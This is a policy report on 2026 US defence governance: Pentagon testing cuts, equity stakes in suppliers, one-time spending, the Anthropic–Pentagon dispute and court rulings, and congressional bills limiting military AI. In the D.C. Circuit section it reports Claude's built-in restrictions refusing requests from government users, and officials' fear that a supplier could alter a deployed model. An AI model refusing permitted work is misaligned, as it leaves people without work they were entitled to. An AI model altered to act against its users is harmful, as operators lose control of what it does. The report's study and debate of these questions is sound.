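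Meeting the 30-day goal for installing new models would make the military less dependent on any one company than it was on Anthropic in February 2026. But a month leaves little time for independent tests, and a new version of a model can fail in ways the old one did not.

The Pentagon had fewer people to run such tests. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the independent testing office from 94 civilian and military staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year, about 0.03 percent of a trillion-dollar budget. The armed services still carry out their own tests, but about half as many people in the office now check their plans and results.

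The office lost staff, but its director's legal duties were not reduced. Members of Congress are still interested in the office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text dated 8 December, has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.

### The Pentagon as a shareholder

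The Pentagon has long supported suppliers with orders, grants and loans. In July 2025 it began to buy shares in them too. It paid $400 million for 15 percent of MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States, and became the company's largest shareholder. It also lent the company money, guaranteed a minimum price for its main product and promised to buy everything a new magnet factory makes, according to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America’s new industrial equity deals* (2026).

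The Pentagon then announced stakes of 10 percent in Trilogy Metals and 40 percent in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. In January 2026 it announced a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's missile business, which makes rocket motors. Much of that business used to be Aerojet Rocketdyne, which Lockheed Martin had tried to buy. The investment was the first of these deals with a company that sells weapons components directly to the military and its prime contractors.

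None of these companies develops frontier models. The closest case is the chipmaker Intel, in which the government took a 9.9 percent stake in August 2025 through the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, called it a marked shift for a country that had generally avoided owning shares in private firms.

Congress has given a few agencies, such as the International Development Finance Corporation, clear authority to buy shares, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. The Pentagon is not one of them. The White House asked for such authority in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, but Congress left it out. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) examines the two laws that officials have cited to justify the Pentagon's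 share purchases and concludes that the purchases are probably unlawful.

One possible legal authority for buying shares is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources and for the development of production capacity. A government lawyer could argue that buying shares develops capacity, because the company spends the money on a factory. But the Act never mentions shares. Press also found no sign that the president had made the formal finding the Act requires or notified Congress, or that the president had obtained approval for spending above $50 million or waived that limit.

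The other law governs the Industrial Base Fund, which pays for strengthening military suppliers. In 2025 Congress gave the fund billions of dollars for "investments", which could include shares. That December, however, Congress listed the forms the fund's spending may take and did not include buying shares. The Pentagon may have a better argument that it has not made public. Mueller (2026), in *‘This pushes the boundaries’*, reports on a legal opinion setting out the administration's rationale for stakes in more than half a dozen companies.

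Courts may never settle the question, because a company that has just received $1 billion will not sue and a taxpayer usually has no right to. Press thinks a competitor that loses a contract to a company the Pentagon partly owns would have the best chance of bringing a case.

Suppose the Pentagon is buying rocket motors and owns 10 percent of one bidder. A rival offers to supply the motors for $500 million. The part-owned company asks for $505 million and expects a profit of $60 million, of which the Pentagon's share is worth $6 million. That share reduces the Pentagon's net cost to $499 million, so the more expensive offer looks $1 million cheaper. The rival loses despite offering the lower price, and has less reason to bid next time.

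The figures are invented, and a contracting officer should ignore the value of the shares. But as Press notes, procurement law doesn't seem to have anticipated an agency having a financial interest in a bidder. The Pentagon's own announcement of the L3Harris deal presented the investment as a way to negotiate long-term purchases and let the government share in the benefits. Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said companies had already complained that the government was putting them at a disadvantage, Breaking Defense reported.

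The conflict of interest extends beyond prices, because the Pentagon also tests its suppliers' products, decides whether to accept late deliveries and advises antitrust officials on mergers. In 1998 the Pentagon opposed Lockheed Martin's proposed purchase of Northrop Grumman, and its case would have been less convincing if it had owned part of Lockheed.

Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told a House committee that shares have advantages over grants because the government can recover its money, the company must also invest its own funds, and each deal sets production milestones. He added that the Pentagon was not seeking control. His arguments for shares are sensible when no private investor will pay for a mine or a smelter. They are less convincing for L3Harris, a large company that could raise money elsewhere, although it might not have expanded as quickly without a guaranteed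 customer.

Gordon (2026), in *Pentagon, Inc*, warns that shareholdings could make the Pentagon financially independent and vastly wealthy. That is a long way off, since the MP Materials and L3Harris investments together equal about 0.13 percent of one year's military budget. A president could gain influence over suppliers much sooner, because a company with the government as its lender, customer and largest shareholder will hesitate to object.

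### The limits the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to let the Office of Strategic Capital buy shares in companies, with restrictions, according to Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). The office lends money to companies that develop critical technologies. Under the proposal, it could invest only in critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. It could put at most $500 million into a company and provide at most 40 percent of the company's total equity investment. The Industrial Base Fund would no longer be able to buy shares.

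Under the bill, the defence secretary would have to review ownership and conflicts of interest before paying any money, notify Congress of investments, and certify that the Pentagon held no board seats or voting rights. A new oversight board, the Economic Defense Unit, would meet every quarter and enforce a schedule of briefings to Congress. The bill would authorise an initial $250 million, which the appropriations committees would still have to approve, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026).

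Under these limits, the office could not repeat the L3Harris deal, which was twice the maximum size and in a sector not on the list. It also could not buy shares in an AI developer. That restriction may prove more important, since a government that owned part of one frontier developer would have a reason to favour it over the rivals the government needs as alternatives.

The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the bill would write a presidential power grab into law. But refusing to legislate has not stopped the Pentagon from buying shares. Congress had already declined to give the Office of Strategic Capital this power (Mueller, 2026, *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power*), and the Pentagon used other laws instead. A narrow power with a spending limit would give Congress more control than it has now. The plan's main weakness is that the defence secretary would review conflicts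 of interest in the department's own investments, which GAO could judge more credibly.

The proposal was still not law in early December. Both chambers released versions of the defence bill on the 8th, with differences left to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

### Money outside the yearly budget

Congress controls most military spending by voting on it every year. It can also provide several years' money at once in a separate law, which budget documents call mandatory spending. In July 2025 Republicans gave the Pentagon roughly $150 billion this way through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget law by simple majority.

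The same law set aside $1 billion, available until September 2027, for purchases under the Defense Production Act. It did not specify what to buy, because the rules of reconciliation discourage such instructions. In 2026 the administration directed much of the money to energy, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Energy Department set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. These total up to $592 million, almost 60 percent of the fund.

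The president had determined that gas supply and the electricity grid were essential to national defence. This was probably legal, since Congress has included energy in the Act's definition of "national defense". Military bases also need electricity. But officials announced the pipeline and the power lines in October, alongside Republican members of Congress who faced contested elections weeks later. In a yearly budget, a committee could have asked why funding a gas pipeline should come before fixing a shortage of rocket motors, but Congress had given up that chance when it provided the money.

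For fiscal year 2027 the administration again requested a large part of its military budget as one-time money. This included $43.4 billion to start multi-year contracts for missiles and other munitions, which the Senate Appropriations Committee called "at best, a contradiction in terms". Manufacturers that must build factories want assurance that orders will continue, which a single payment doesn't provide. Stopgap laws also extend only yearly spending, so they don't fund one-time programmes when Congress fails to pass a budget on time.

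The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into its yearly bill, according to its *Defense, 2027*. The bill includes $40.6 billion for new multi-year contracts for nine munitions, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and $5.7 billion for the F-35. It also adds $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which moves more drone spending into the regular budget.

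If Congress funded Golden Dome through a one-time law, the Pentagon could spend the money over several years, and Congress would need a new law to take any of it back. With yearly bills, the committee can review the first year's results before it provides the second year's money, and a programme manager who ignores its questions risks a cut. The committee has less of this power over the munitions, because a multi-year contract also commits future budgets. It warned the Pentagon not to use such contracts for designs that were still changing.

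The senators reasserted control over spending without trying to reduce it. Their bill exceeds the administration's request for annual funding by almost $92 billion, and a Republican majority wrote it for a Republican president. A legislature can evidently defend its authority over spending while agreeing with most of the spending. But this was a committee's bill, and in early December Congress was still funding the Pentagon through a stopgap law.

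### Which checks cause delay

Removing the yearly vote did not guarantee that the Pentagon would spend the one-time 2025 money quickly. Almost a year after the law passed, it had committed only half, a slower rate than for ordinary appropriations. The size of the sum and the types of project may explain some of the delay, but the slow pace suggests that yearly review is not the main obstacle to speed.

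Congress causes some of the worst delays by failing to pass budgets on time. In fiscal year 2025 the armed forces operated under stopgap funding for the entire year, for the first time in their history. Stopgap laws usually prevent the Pentagon from starting new programmes or increasing production. Passing budgets on time would speed up purchases without weakening oversight.

Other checks do delay the start of a contract: companies must prepare cost data, officers must agree on requirements, and a losing bidder's protest can suspend the work. Congress can often remove these delays while keeping the protection. For example, an incumbent supplier can profit from a protest it has no chance of winning, because it may keep its old contract while GAO considers the case. Under the new law, such a company can lose up to 5 percent of what it is paid in the meantime, but only if GAO finds the protest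 frivolous, so companies with reasonable complaints do not risk the penalty (Morgan Lewis, *Defense Funding and Policies Set for Next Year*, 2025).

Testing often reveals problems that delay a weapon and is then blamed for the delay. The F-35, for example, arrived late because its hardware and software were not ready. But tests can also delay a weapon that works, especially if officials plan them late or lack test ranges. Cutting the staff who review test plans could make these delays worse.

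Post-contract audits, notices to Congress and published ownership reviews take very little time from the people building weapons, and removing them mainly makes mistakes harder to find. Some delays have nothing to do with legal checks. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes lawmakers who worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible powers it already has, and who want to make it report on its progress. A rocket-motor plant takes years to build, so spending a few weeks checking who profits from it would barely delay the first delivery.

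## Who sets the limits on military AI: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required AI contracts to include a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic would not sign the clause unless it excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

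### Two limits the Pentagon had accepted

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

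Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute. In lethal autonomous warfare, a model could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met and launch a weapon with no person involved.

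In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept these two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed each other draft contract wording.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes kill people, an objection that a better model could remove. His objection to mass surveillance was partly technical too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of people's movements but lack the analysts to turn them into profiles of millions of citizens,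 and AI could do that work. This argument is about what the law should be, and a company has no special authority to settle that question.

Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He described this as a demand for a role in approving operations, while the judge described it as an offer to be flexible. Both descriptions are fair, because such an arrangement would let the company grant exceptions but also refuse them.

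### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

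The Act was not well suited to this dispute. Priority over other customers would not have helped the Pentagon, because the two sides disagreed about terms. The Act's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Government lawyers could have answered that the president's separate power to allocate services is broader. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so neither argument was tested.

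Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but allowed six months for the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on them. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations.

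Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. The designation relied on a four-page memo, dated 2 March, in which Michael called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

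### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had invoked two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, out of concern that foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and agencies across the government can use it.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Those in the Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that an agency or its contractors use |
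| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Kind of harm | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Supplier's right to respond | None in the statute before exclusion | Before exclusion, unless national security is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

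Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law lets a defence secretary stop contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated work. Government lawyers conceded this in California. They also said contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But they would not agree to a court order blocking Hegseth's announcement.

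Because the 2018 law sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had to split its case. On 9 March it petitioned that court against the designation under the 2018 law and sued in San Francisco over everything else. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation under the older law and the orders of 27 February. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It compared the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law, even though the California court had stopped it from doing so under the older one.

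### The California judgment

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but objected to it also punishing Anthropic.

To support its free speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that the Constitution protected its statements, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial reason for the response. Lin found all three. Hegseth had condemned the company's "arrogance" and rhetoric in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. It pointed out that Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without penalty and that officials acted only after he rejected the contract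 terms. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and that nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

She also found that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a risk. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the model is running on the military's systems. Pentagon staff and cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it. By late March the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do this, and that being stubborn over a contract does not make a company a saboteur.

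The procedure was also poor. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Anthropic had no chance to correct the mistake about its access to deployed models before the penalty took effect. Hegseth stated that nothing less intrusive would work but gave no sign that anyone had considered an alternative, such as ending the contract.

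Lin rejected Anthropic's broader claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to tell agencies what to stop using. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's judgment and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. That left officials unsure whether the model would work when they needed it.

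Anthropic had argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority found no such limit in the law and read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for whatever reason. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that what matters is what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court.

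The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that officials had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and their reasons, then given it a fair chance to contest them. It also concluded that officials had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term they considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a system, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice.

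Both sides have a good argument from the wording. Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, which suggests it meant the newer law to reach further. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts usually read the last item in such a list in light of the others. If a company sells the army software licensed for 1,000 users and the program locks out the 1,001st, the company is controlling how its product works and denying someone its use. That could count as manipulation under the majority's definition, though the defence secretary would still have to find that national security required an exclusion and that no milder measure would be enough. The protection those two findings offer depends on how closely judges examine them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority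 for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

### How far the rulings conflict

The judgments concern different laws and different measures, so both can stand. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin also considered a ban covering agencies with no national security role, and a boycott that nobody defended as lawful.

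The D.C. Circuit and Lin disagree on motive and on some of the facts. One of Claude's refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew. The dispute over the operation abroad began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use. Lin found that the company took no action and that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. The D.C. Circuit saw such incidents as reasonable grounds for doubt, while Lin saw them as ordinary dealings between a supplier and its customer.

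The evidence on motive supports the D.C. Circuit's account of what set off the dispute. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, and he made the threat conditional on refusal. But the government later told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, which she took as a concession that signing would not have spared the company. The refusal also does not explain why a housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the army could not buy Anthropic's software for its accounts department. Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, fits those measures better.

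On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

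### Removing Claude

The time an organisation needs to replace a product roughly indicates how much it depends on that product. Most civilian agencies needed very little time to replace Claude. The government's personnel office blocked it on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The government's lawyers said these agencies were choosing among optional AI models. The Pentagon gave itself until 1 September to replace Claude, which was the only frontier model on its classified networks and which contractors had built into their own products.

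Accounts of what happened next conflict. Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But the government's lawyers, arguing against an injunction, told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House was discussing further cooperation on Mythos that month. In October, after the deadline had passed, Toh and Mullins raised their doubts about a replacement for Claude.

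The slow removal might reflect the lawsuits as much as technical dependence, since Lin's order had suspended one of the two designations. The lawsuits are a weaker explanation for the National Security Agency's use of Mythos. No court had ordered anyone to adopt a new Anthropic model, and an agency that believed the company might poison its software would be very unlikely to adopt one.

The May agreements with eight other suppliers ended, at least on paper, Anthropic's position as the Pentagon's only supplier of a frontier model for classified use. The Pentagon could plan to replace Anthropic's model in six months, whereas replacing the F-35 would take more than ten years.

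### The same clause for other suppliers

Hegseth's directive covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so new suppliers face the any-lawful-use clause from the start of negotiations. Axios reported that Anthropic was the only developer to refuse it. OpenAI maintained that its agreement for classified networks had safer terms than Anthropic's. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, and the safeguards can't be properly assessed from either company's description without the full contract.

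The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a rule that would put a similar clause into those agencies' AI contracts. The refusals at the disease control agency show why a civilian buyer might want one, because researchers studying a dangerous virus need answers that a public chatbot should withhold. But a clause this broad would also cover tax, immigration and benefits records, which an official would need to investigate political opponents on a large scale. A supplier that objected to this use could no longer prohibit it in the contract.

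### Policy made by contract

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei. AFPI, a think tank close to the administration, was the only outside group to file a brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This objection applies even if the supplier's limits are good. People who welcome Anthropic's rule on surveillance may feel differently about Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea, but both were decisions by a private company about how a government could fight.

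Anthropic's position also has a democratic basis. A free country does not normally compel a company to sell something for a purpose it believes to be dangerous, and people who understand a technology must be able to warn the public about it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so Anthropic was not holding a veto in the usual sense, although such an offer is less useful to a customer with no replacement ready. Anthropic also had less practical control than Musk, because it could not switch Claude off or see whether officials were keeping to the two limits.

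Neither side's preferred arrangement gives elected legislators much of a role. Two men used private emails to negotiate the limits on surveillance of Americans, and the public can read about those emails because of a lawsuit. Limits that a developer trains into a model are no more democratic, since the developer writes them and can change them in the next version. Contract limits last only as long as the customer stays. Anthropic kept its two rules, and the Pentagon signed with companies that had accepted its clause.

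But "any lawful use" also leaves a gap, because it rules out only what the law prohibits. The main directive on autonomous weapons is only Pentagon policy, so in that area the clause largely lets the Pentagon set its own limits. Congress could set limits that bind the military and its suppliers equally, and some members have introduced bills to do so. Until one passes, each side can fairly accuse the other of making policy without authority.

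### Bargaining power on each side

Anthropic was the only supplier of a frontier model on classified networks, the strongest position that supplier concentration can offer, but it still did not get its terms. Its position gave it time, since the Pentagon could not immediately do without Claude, and probably made officials who wanted Mythos more cautious. A supplier in that position could do more harm if it could shut off its product remotely, as SpaceX can, or if no competitor were willing to replace it.

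The executive had much stronger means of pressure. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company told Lin that, by its own estimate, the full set of measures could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times as much. Its business kept growing while Lin's injunction was in force, though more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. A large technology company can afford to give up a Pentagon contract, but being shut out by everyone who sells to the Pentagon would cost it far more, and other suppliers now know that an official can threaten this.

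Hegseth needed no one's consent to do this. Lin suspended the widest measures within a month, which is fast for a court, but she issued her final judgment exactly six months after the order, and the D.C. Circuit issued its own a month later. Congress had included an earlier check in the older law by requiring the defence secretary to tell the relevant committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters without this information, and Congress did not ask for it.

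## What legislatures have done to keep watch on military AI

Congress had required Hegseth to explain why milder measures against Anthropic would not work, but did not object when his letters omitted the explanation. Besides a legal right to information, legislators therefore need to understand what they receive, be free to use it, and have the power to stop something. None of the measures on military AI that members of Congress proposed in 2026 had become law by 9 December, though some older provisions were in force.

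| Measure | What it does | Who gets the information | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDAA for 2026, section 1061 | Opens the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons, and its legal reasoning, to more scrutiny | Congress | In force |
| NDAA for 2026, section 6602 | Makes intelligence agencies track how well and how safely their AI works | Each agency | In force |
| AI Guardrails Act | Bans or restricts three uses of AI | Congress, through notices | Introduced in March |
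| Senate committee's NDAA for 2027 | Sets standards for human control and testing, and bans some uses | The Pentagon, through a store of incident reports | Committee approved it in June |
| House committee's NDAA for 2027 | Tells the Pentagon to update its own policy | Mainly the Pentagon | Committee approved it in June |
| Gillibrand's June bill | Makes contractors report AI incidents | The Pentagon, then two committees | Introduced, without cosponsors |
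| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Makes large AI contractors report security and model problems | The Pentagon | Proposed by October |

### Limits in the Senate's defence bill

Less than three weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI to spy on Americans, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons (*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, 2026). The first two bans resemble the limits Anthropic had wanted in its contract. As law, they would apply whichever company supplied the model, so a competitor could not win the contract by dropping them.

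The defence secretary could issue a written waiver of the bill's ban on autonomous killing, but could not delegate the decision. Congress would receive an unclassified notice within five days, though Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the Pentagon could put the important details in a classified annex. The bill would therefore make the defence secretary personally responsible for such a weapon without necessarily preventing it.

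In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar limits into its version of the 2027 NDAA. Slotkin presents them as coming from her own act, but Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the wording to a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the wording into the base text, the draft the committee works from. Slotkin had told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that a controversial provision would not have got that far.

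Pentagon policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but never clearly defined that phrase. The Senate text is more specific and would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to send them adequate data and record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that it worked in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. A central repository would hold records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's contribution was meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

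Suppose an autonomous drone destroys an ambulance. Under the Senate text, investigators could look up what its sensors detected, why the software treated the vehicle as a target and what the operator saw. They might also find in the repository that the same software had made a similar mistake in an exercise. Without those records, they would have to rely mostly on the operator's memory. But the Pentagon would hold the records, so Congress would benefit only if a committee asked for them and had staff who could interpret them.

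The committee also wanted to write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive internal rules but not statutes, would then be unable to waive the review. On 5 June, five days before the committee finished its work, Trump had signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive that contains the review. If the Senate text became law, the new directive could not require less than the law does.

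The senators also supported the military's adoption of AI. According to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, they urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and their bill would create a four-star command for drones and help spread AI agents across the department. Sen. Elissa Slotkin proposed amendments to keep the military from going to polling places or seizing ballots, but she reported afterwards that Republicans had defeated them on a party-line vote. The senators found it easier to agree on limits for AI than on limits for the president, although the danger of an obedient automated force comes largely from its commander.

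### Nuclear targeting, surveillance and testing

The Senate text prohibits AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose the targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill on 2 June that would have prohibited this. In a crisis the president might have only minutes to choose among prepared options. If AI had selected the targets and estimated the casualties for each option, the president would still make the decision, but would base it mostly on judgements that nobody had time to check.

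The omission is defensible, because planners have used computers to match warheads with targets for decades and a broad ban could cover ordinary software that works well. A narrower rule could require people to review every AI-assisted target list in peacetime, when there is time to find mistakes.

The text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Slotkin's bill would generally require a legal basis for monitoring a particular individual or group. The wording matters because, if a law bans only illegal surveillance, an agency could use AI to analyse lawfully bought location records, an example Amodei gives, and argue that it had done nothing illegal.

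The Senate committee gave the testing office new duties, but the office lost about half its staff in 2025, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. It is one of the few bodies that could explain an AI weapon's failures to legislators without going through the officials who bought the weapon. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) regard the measures in Congress as progress but argue that they leave important gaps in the protection of civilians.

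### The House provisions and the December text

The House Armed Services Committee wrote less detailed rules and left more for the Pentagon to decide. But its rules reach further in one respect, because they would direct the Pentagon to extend its policy on autonomous weapons to AI that helps plan missions and select targets. A Hudson Institute analyst called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The committee also wanted a central repository of the country's test facilities and regional hubs where the military could test weapons.

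The wider policy would cover software such as Maven, which does not fire weapons but influences what they hit. By officials' figures, Maven helped identify and bomb about one target every three minutes in the first days of the war with Iran. Many teams can work at once, so this rate does not show how long people spent considering each target. But a rule that covers only weapons, and not target lists, could miss hurried approvals.

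Other members wanted Congress to learn more before it set limits. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, filed an amendment to request a review of the risks of the Pentagon's advanced AI, including its use in domestic surveillance, according to the House Rules Committee (2026).

Members put AI provisions into the NDAA because Congress has passed one every year since 1961, but doing so exposes those provisions to disputes over the rest of the bill. In July 2026 the main dispute was over the war with Iran. Senate Democrats, whose party had written most of the AI limits, blocked the Senate version. A week later the House passed its own version 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans had also arranged to attach a voter identification bill. Slotkin had voted against the NDAA in committee because of the war,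 although she said it contained her AI act.

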